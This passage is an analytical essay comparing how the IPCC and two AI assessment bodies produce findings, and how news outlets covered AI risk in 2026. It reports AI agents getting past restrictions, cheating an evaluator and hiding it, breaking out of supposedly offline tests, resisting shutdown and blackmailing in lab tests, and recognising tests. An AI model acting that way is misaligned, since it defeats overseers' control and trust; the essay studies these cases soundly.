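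Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* calls this "approval", the strictest of three kinds of endorsement. Delegates have to agree on every sentence, although the authors can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support. The full report needs only "acceptance", which doesn't involve line-by-line discussion. Once the responsible working group has approved a summary, even the Panel as a whole cannot change it, according to another IPCC fact sheet.

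This procedure gave reporters unusual protection. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and from George W. Bush's administration, for example, agreed to the 2007 summary, which found that humans had very probably caused most of the recent warming. If a politician from either country disputed the finding, a journalist could point out that their own government had accepted it. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, call this endorsement "a key element of the perceived success of the organisation". *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, traces how the approved sentences reappear in ministers' speeches and media coverage.

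Governments can use the same procedure to take statements out. At the approval session for the IPCC's latest synthesis report, in 2023, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line didn't appear, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. EcoWatch also blames the United States and China for weakening the summary. Reporters who treat the summary as everything scientists know will therefore sometimes understate the science. But a source that errs towards caution is convenient for reporters who expect to be called alarmists.

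The IPCC is also slow, with five to eight years between its assessments of the physical science. Unlike the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, AI changes in that time. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) tracks scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. The top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe systems that were no longer in use.

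### Two faster bodies

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, about a year after the first. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises the writers. Governments can influence the report through those advisers, but they don't approve it.

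The UN AI panel is closer to the IPCC in its official standing. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies, and it can add briefs on particular subjects. Its co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year, but governments do not vote on what the panel writes.

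| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Hundreds of authors, mostly nominees of governments and observer organisations | More than 100 expert contributors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Outside scrutiny of drafts | Two main review rounds, with published replies to comments | An advisory panel that some 30 countries and organisations nominated | None described in the preliminary report |
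| Government approval of the text | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
| Frequency | Full assessments five to eight years apart | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs |

Reporters compared the panel with the IPCC from the start. When the panel's members took office in February 2026, SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, described the panel as aiming to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate. At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July, an AFP reporter asked whether the panel was repeating the IPCC's mistake of describing a problem for decades without telling governments what to do.

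Bengio replied that the UN had deliberately separated the science from the policy, which governments discuss in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN's transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen it had advised the AI panel to work differently.

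Bengio has a point, since Saudi Arabia could not have deleted a sentence from the panel's report. But the IPCC was so useful to reporters because they could tell a hostile politician that his own government had accepted the finding he was rejecting. The panel gave up that advantage, since no government has agreed to any of its findings.

### The American vote

This weakness matters most in the United States. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going far beyond its mandate and expertise and had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" (AP, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

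Lovelace was objecting to the UN's authority over AI. She didn't dispute any scientific finding, and the panel had not yet published one. A reporter shouldn't present the vote as evidence that American scientists doubt the panel's conclusions. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel.

The vote may still limit what the panel can find out. According to the panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and the country had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. The panel notes that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. IPCC authors can read published measurements, but an AI assessor often needs a company's permission to see how a model behaved.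 The panel cannot demand that information, and the US government, which is best placed to help, has refused to recognise the panel's role.

### "Broad, but not unilateral, agreement"

The panel has a mandate to record where scientists agree and where they don't. Its members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" of the preliminary report. They presumably meant "unanimous", because they also write that no member has to endorse every point.

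At the launch, the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the report differently. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different backgrounds had to negotiate over the most contested claims. She also called it "the minimum we all agree on". Taken literally, this means that all 40 members support every sentence in the report. The written disclaimer does not guarantee this, and a reporter should rely on the disclaimer over a remark at a press conference.

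The report shows most clearly how far apart researchers are when it discusses economics. It contrasts forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which full automation raises output roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also compares a study that found a 15% relative decline in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect.

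The report is much vaguer about catastrophic risk. The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability and does not say how many members consider such an outcome likely. It is more definite about the present, finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

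The panel wrote the report quickly. It first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published on 1 July. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The panel describes no outside review and calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests most of the consultation was still to come. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain had urged them to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Without such procedures, outsiders can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between members.

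The two AI bodies are also not independent of each other, so a journalist who cites both reports as separate confirmation of the same point may be citing much of the same evidence twice. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. Bengio also takes an active part in debates about AI policy, as he told reporters at the launch. None of this makes the findings wrong, and he could not simply dictate them to 39 colleagues.

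### The panel in the news

In July, reporters treated the UN panel much as they treat the IPCC. The Reuters story, which Pakistan's Express Tribune ran as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), quoted Bengio and Guterres but no opponents. It opened with the warning that there are "no guarantees" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

That was close to something Bengio had said, and the headline fairly represented the report's phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But scientists could say that many technologies come with no such guarantee, and some readers will take "no guarantee that it won't" to mean "it probably will". Reuters called the report preliminary but left out the members' disclaimer and the three-month timetable. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, misstated the concern, which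 was that AI is outpacing scientists' understanding of it.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", timed for the world leaders arriving in New York. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also said that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

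Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put the most dramatic phrase in the headline of *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) and left out that explanation. Its readers would have concluded that the panel was sounding an alarm.

Readers of AFP got nearly the opposite impression from an event in New York on the same day. New Vision, in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), ran the agency's story in full. It reported that "several experts" on the panel had warned against apocalyptic rhetoric, and quoted three of them:

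- Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, was answering AFP's question about recent warnings, particularly Jacob Coxon's. She said that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".
- Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if either "everything is going to die" or "it doesn't really matter". The truth, she said, was "far more nuanced".
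- Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He warned that if one side shouts, the other can shout too, and called for a rational discussion that covers both the uncertainty and "the severity of the risks".

None of these quotations contains the word "apocalyptic", and none of the three speakers said the danger was imaginary. Barral, who came closest to AFP's summary, works for a company that builds advanced AI, and AFP identified her employer. Ressa criticised both people who dismiss the risk and people who exaggerate it, but the headline covered only one of these criticisms.

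The story lost more of its qualifications as other outlets picked it up. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) attributed the warning to the "UN AI Panel" itself, as though 40 experts had adopted a position. China's *Global Times* went further. Its article *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts"; Chen, 2026) retold AFP's report and added a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. It also changed Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone into a claim that it will.

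An editor could therefore have cited the UN panel that week as proof that AI was slipping out of control or as proof that the fears were overblown. The IPCC's caution didn't prevent similar trouble, such as the headlines about having 12 years to avoid catastrophe. But reporters covering the IPCC could at least check a headline against a summary that scientists and governments had agreed on word by word. In September, AI reporters had an unedited brief, a more dramatic press release and some remarks from individual members, which were easy to confuse.

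### Which claims the AI bodies can support

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel wrongly blamed the model for the break-in, which they attribute to a failure of security and oversight at OpenAI. They want companies held liable under existing law. They also criticise the panel's "structural opacity" and its language. The panel cautions in its brief that words such as "goal" and "try" don't imply a humanlike mind, but also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group.

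The critics' complaint about language is stronger than their complaint about blame, because the panel did not ignore OpenAI's conduct. Its press release describes neglected cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson" of the incident, and the brief discusses legal liability. Still, given the disagreement, a reporter can cite the panel more safely for what the agents did than for why they did it, and a story that addresses why should include the critics.

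Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles extinction. According to the passage they quote, some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". They think this apparent neutrality supports a contested story about catastrophe. But the panel's mandate to record disagreement requires it to say that experts disagree, and the sentence may be the most useful one that either AI body has given reporters. A journalist who quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, or Huang's of 0%, can add that a UN scientific panel knows of no reliable estimate.

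Reporters can also rely on the panel for several claims about current AI: that models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests, that nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that companies largely design the tests of their own products. They don't need to find somebody to deny these claims, though they should mention that the panel's report is preliminary. For a claim that depends on wide expert scrutiny, the International AI Safety Report is probably the safer source, because it has more contributors and a separate panel of advisers.

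Journalists can't yet cite either body as evidence that scientists expect AI to cause a catastrophe, or that they don't. The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it doesn't assess autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological risks that fall within the military domain.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could gain authority. On its *Preliminary Report* web page, it promises more consultation with scientists and a further annual report in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Reporters could cite the panel with much more confidence if it published outside reviewers' comments with its replies, and recorded which findings its members disputed and how many objected. It may not have long to make these changes, because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference, and whether they should continue, in the session that begins in September 2027.

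## How the evidence for warming differs from the evidence for AI risk

Outside review would make the findings of the UN's AI panel easier to trust, but it couldn't supply evidence that researchers don't yet have. The IPCC began with more than a century of physics to assess, while the AI panel started in 2026 with a few years of test results, many of them from AI companies testing their own models.

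### How scientists know that people are warming the planet

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down, so more of these gases means a warmer surface. The physicist John Tyndall measured this absorption in a London laboratory in 1859, almost four decades before Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming it could cause.

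Air bubbles trapped in ice before industrialisation contain about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Charles David Keeling found about 315 when he began regular measurements in Hawaii in 1958, and the figure is now above 420. The isotopes in the added carbon match those in fossil fuels.

Several groups independently compile the temperature record. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted their work, so he assembled a team at Berkeley, funded in part by a foundation of the oil magnate Charles Koch, to check it. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it.

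The pattern of warming also points to a human cause. A brighter sun would have warmed both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the air near the ground but cool the stratosphere. Balloons and satellites later recorded that pattern, although ozone loss explains some of the cooling. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming, which was about all the warming that had occurred.

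Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 temperature projections, from climate models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. That rose to 14 when the team accounted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected too much warming, mostly because he expected greenhouse gases to build up faster than they did.

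These findings could be wrong for different reasons, so their agreement is strong evidence. A fault in the thermometer records would not change how much infrared carbon dioxide absorbs, and a fault in a computer model would not change what balloons recorded. If three methods each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly pointing to a human cause, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a thousand. If they shared one bad assumption, it could still be one in ten. Real methods are never wholly unrelated, so this calculation overstates the strength of their agreement, but it explains what is wrong with a debate format. A reporter who gives half a story to someone with a theory about solar cycles invites readers to weigh one objection against one finding, even though the objection does not affect most of the other findings.

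### What researchers have observed in AI

The best-measured part of the case for AI risk is that the systems are becoming more capable. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests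 to tell them apart.

Measurements of AI ability, like Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide, track something that keeps rising. But AI researchers have no equivalent of Tyndall's finding that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. They have no tested relationship between the rise in ability and the amount of danger it brings.

Laboratory tests provide more direct evidence of danger. After the 2025 experiments in which models resorted to blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four other kinds of failure in simulations: models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached whistleblowers. Neither these simulations nor the blackmail experiments show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Good scores can also mislead. The UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading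 results. Climate scientists don't face this problem with carbon dioxide, because measuring it doesn't change how much infrared it absorbs.

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems, though most of the known ones began as tests. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so customers should not expect such behaviour at the same rate.

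Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth, from January, only while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude itself reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts in the second stage of that search.

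The remaining evidence consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) described most current language models as "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly behave as their developers intend, but he was very worried about later ones. Good or bad behavior in today's models therefore doesn't settle whether he is right.

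### What the panel concluded about the break-in

The incident at Hugging Face has received the most outside scrutiny. A September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. The panel concluded that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

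Researchers had long argued that loss of control would need a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, Yoshua Bengio said "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also warned that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

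The panel pointed to neglected cybersecurity at OpenAI and to a more worrying explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Tucker and colleagues blame the company's oversight and questioned why the panel had chosen this incident first. Better security would prevent many repeats if poor security was the main cause, but if training produces the goals, the problem could return in systems that are harder to contain. One incident can't show how much each cause contributed.

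### "Far from adequate"

METR's October review of Anthropic is harder to summarise in a headline. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, where Anthropic had previously rated it "very low". The argument relied on a chain of claims, such as that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think Anthropic's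 monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

These conclusions are consistent, just as a building inspector can think a house will probably stand through the winter and still reject the engineer's calculations. But METR based its reassurance on the models' limited abilities, and its own measurements show abilities growing quickly. The judgment applied to models from July and could be out of date within a few releases.

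A newspaper could have reported METR's review of the risk report as an endorsement or as a condemnation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported both the criticism and the endorsement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

The terms of the review also belong in a story about it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

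METR had far more access for two documents it published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outside scientists still can't check METR's reasoning. Even METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

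### Four differences that affect a news story

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, so researchers can't study earlier cases. Modern civilisation hasn't been through extreme warming either, but geologists can study warming from the planet's past. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon accompanied roughly 5°C of warming. Reporters covering AI risk should say which steps towards catastrophe researchers have observed and which they are inferring.

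AI companies also control most of the evidence about their own models, whereas Muller could get the thermometer readings he needed to test the temperature record. When a company announces a reassuring or alarming result, a reporter needs to ask who else has seen the data and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing.

Evidence about AI risk goes out of date quickly, whereas Tyndall's measurement still holds and later ones add to it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month, and the companies may soon replace those systems. Anthropic says one limitation of its own report is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A story should therefore name the model and the date of the test.

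For both warming and AI, the outcome depends on how people respond to the warning. Climate scientists can state how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, but AI researchers can't yet say how much a given safeguard reduces the danger. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety, and the British institute stopped giving models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. If no worse incident follows, reporters will struggle to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was smaller than people feared.

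### Climate science has open questions too

Someone who wants AI coverage to follow the example of climate journalism could object that this comparison sets the strongest part of climate science against the weakest part of AI research. Climate scientists are also unsure about tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. In 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that the Atlantic's overturning circulation would not collapse before 2100. It couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by then under very high emissions, because nobody understands ice sheets well enough. A year later it declined to give a range for the global economic damage from warming, because published estimates varied too widely and their methods were hard to compare.

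The objection is partly right. Reporters cover possible ice-sheet collapse seriously without proof that it will happen, and they can do the same for loss of control of AI. But that doesn't justify leaving dissenters out of stories about either.

The evidence for climate tipping points is also stronger than the evidence for an AI catastrophe. Scientists know the physics of melting ice, can measure glaciers every year, and have geological traces of past collapses. Estimates of the economic damage from warming are more like AI forecasts, because both depend on how whole societies will respond to conditions they haven't faced before.

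### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel's "evidence dilemma" is that governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but may lose the chance to act while they wait for it. If they act early, they may impose costly rules against a danger that turns out to be small or different from what anyone expected.

Journalists face a milder version of this dilemma because they can publish an incomplete finding, say that it is incomplete, and update it later. But anyone with a frightening theory could use the dilemma to explain why they lack evidence. Reporters can ask both that person and sceptics what result would change their minds.

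Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. She has a stake in such work as one of METR's investigators, but she admits that METR kept its prompts and code private in the Hugging Face case.

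Shared incident records would help too because, as the UN panel notes, no single company or country sees enough failures to spot every pattern. The records would be useful to reporters only if they included how many times the systems ran without trouble.

The most valuable evidence would show how models' behaviour changes as they become more capable. Independent teams could predict in writing how often the next generation of models will break its instructions, test the models in conditions the models can't distinguish from ordinary use, and publish the results whatever the outcome. If misconduct grew more serious with each generation despite better training, warnings about AI would be supported by something like the tested forecasts of climate science. If misconduct kept falling as abilities rose, and outside teams found the same, people who expect AI to remain under control would have much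 better evidence than they have now.

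## Whether AI news repeats the faults of early climate news

Media scholars can already study AI news as the Boykoffs studied climate news. Much of the research on AI news counts topics or measures tone, and neither method can reveal false balance.

### What outlets in six countries cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms that English-language outlets in six countries attributed to AI. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 40 AI terms between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing aggregators and press-release services, they had 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 articles because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The sample therefore underrepresents subscription newspapers, the kind the Boykoffs studied.

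GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted each into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications. The researchers labelled 300 harms by hand to check the sorting. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found.

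The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned a given kind of harm. One article could mention several.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious actors | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
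| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

American and South African outlets wrote most often about jobs, inequality and the environment, while outlets in the other four countries wrote most often about misuse. Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared most often in Israeli articles (21.4%) and American ones (20.0%).

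These figures don't show how much of the news concerned catastrophic risk, because the categories mix it with lesser risks. The category that made up a fifth of the articles includes both chatbots whose safeguards break easily and systems that might annihilate humankind. Advice to terrorists on biological weapons counts as misuse, and loss of human autonomy falls into a category about how people interact with AI, which had the least coverage (9.3%). Still, the emphasis on jobs, fraud and misinformation makes it unlikely that extinction dominated AI news before 2025.

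### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-rated outlets mentioned misuse in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-rated outlets. Left-rated outlets wrote more about social, economic and environmental harm, which appeared in 36.7% of their articles, compared with 25.7% for right-rated outlets. The figures for right-rated outlets are based on only about 460 of some 7,900 articles.

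Right-rated and left-rated outlets often meant opposite things when they reported the same kind of harm. On discrimination, right-rated outlets complained that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia skewed it against conservatives. Left-rated outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly flagged as a carjacking suspect. On the safety of AI systems, the examples from left-rated outlets described products too crude to trust, while right-rated outlets warned of extinction and loss of control.

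That pattern may not have lasted. In September 2026 some of the most scornful reactions to extinction warnings came from conservative commentators. The Boykoffs thought the politicisation of climate change had helped to push newspapers into balancing opposing views, so a party split over AI would be a bad sign for later coverage. But a few columns are weak evidence of such a split, and politicians in both parties were calling for hearings or a pause.

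### Tone and sources

North American news stresses the dangers of AI more than news elsewhere does, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that this difference shrinks substantially after allowing for how negative North American reporting is in general. A newspaper that makes AI sound alarming may cover most subjects that way. To show that reporters exaggerate the dangers of AI in particular, a researcher would have to compare their AI stories with their other stories.

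Large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still a small field, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). One study it cites proposes four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the belief that society should speed up technology), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. A "balanced" story could still misrepresent what experts think, because balancing the narratives doesn't ensure that the story reports the evidence accurately.

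There are fewer findings on whom reporters quote. In *An industry-led debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that about a third of the sources in the articles they studied came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. That was four years before ChatGPT, when AI news was often about product announcements, so the proportions may be different today.

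### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. By 13 September, the posts had drawn 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones had not. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face and an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, had already persuaded more outsiders that AI concerned them. Lambert also observed that "fear sells", and that some of the most extreme views held by people worried about AI safety had reached the public.

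Television picked up the story within days. A Fox News column, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), described "a tidal wave of media coverage". Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox that there was "hard proof" that nobody knew how to control highly capable AI, and warned on Ari Melber's MS NOW programme that humanity could face "lights out". In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) wrote that ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" on the evening news. Bonilla, who writes for NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog, preferred CBS because it let viewers decide. That is the traditional defence of balanced reporting. It was a poor defence for coverage of the cause of warming by the late 1990s, but experts are divided on the chance of extinction from AI, so CBS may have been right.

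Coxon became famous for a sentence saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A reporter can check whether they believe this by asking them. Accounts that quote only the end of the sentence make it look like Coxon's own forecast, which nobody can check yet.

Dismissals came just as fast. President Trump called the extinction fears a "hoax", as Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) noted in an attack on the network anchors. Lennard (2026) argued from the left, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. The French media critic Thibault Prévost (2026) called the week a media panic that delighted the industry in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all").

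The *Irish Times* ran several similar columns. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, wrote on 19 September that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and the industry's demand for capital. Three days later Linehan complained in the same newspaper that coverage offered few answers. In December Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, objected that the people warning of doom never name a project to shut down or a person to punish. Reporters could fairly ask them to do so. But her "doomsday klaxon" of the week was a call by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Grouping this specific precaution against a specific threat with predictions of extinction makes both harder to judge.

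In *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an 18 September episode of WNYC's *On the Media*, the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman discussed two competing stories about AI, one that plays up its power and one that plays it down. He thinks both sides risk misunderstanding the technology and what to do about it. If he is right, a reporter who quotes one person from each side may give readers two distorted accounts and no reliable description of what AI can do.

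The Fox columnist admits that journalists "have little idea how serious that threat is" and argues that if technologists can't agree, people who cover everything from politics to war can hardly be expected to know. Science reporters of the 1990s were in a similar position, but they could consult the IPCC. The UN AI panel knows of no reliable estimate of the extinction risk, so scientists also lacked some of the answers that readers found missing in September.

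### How to test AI news for false balance

Allaham and colleagues coded which risks an article mentions, but not whom it quotes or how much weight it gives each view. They called for further work on how outlets frame the risks. A study on the Boykoffs' model would need to code both the sources quoted and the weight given to each view, then compare the results with a benchmark of expert opinion.

Coders cannot tell from an article's text alone whether it balances opposing views accurately, because that depends on how many qualified researchers hold each view. For example, an article might give equal space to Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and to Jensen Huang, who puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Leaving aside that the two estimates cover different periods, the article would give Hubinger too much space if nearly all qualified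 researchers thought the danger negligible, and Huang too much if nearly all thought it grave. If researchers were divided, equal space might be accurate.

The study would therefore have to examine one claim at a time, as the Boykoffs did when they separated the causes of warming from policy. Benchmarks already exist for some claims.

| Claim in the story | Present benchmark | What coders could judge |
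|---|---|---|
| People use AI to do harm | Documented cases and wide agreement among experts | Whether a denial gets equal space, which would be false balance |
| Nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous AI | A preliminary finding of the UN AI panel | The same, but provisionally |
| People are likely to lose control of AI | Experts divided | Whether the story reports the division |
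| AI will probably cause human extinction | Most researchers surveyed think it unlikely, but no estimate is reliable | Whether the story presents one person's number as the view of the field |

The Boykoffs' four categories suit the first two claims, which a source can accept or reject, but work poorly for the others because experts who disagree about a probability can't easily be sorted into "for" and "against". For those claims, coders would do better to record every estimate in a story, with the event it refers to and the date, and compare the range with the range in expert surveys from the same year.

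They should also record each source's employer, past employers and financial interest, and whether the story disclosed them. Former employees need their own category. Coxon, for example, knows the companies from the inside but was attacking them, so it would be misleading to count him as either an industry voice or an outsider.

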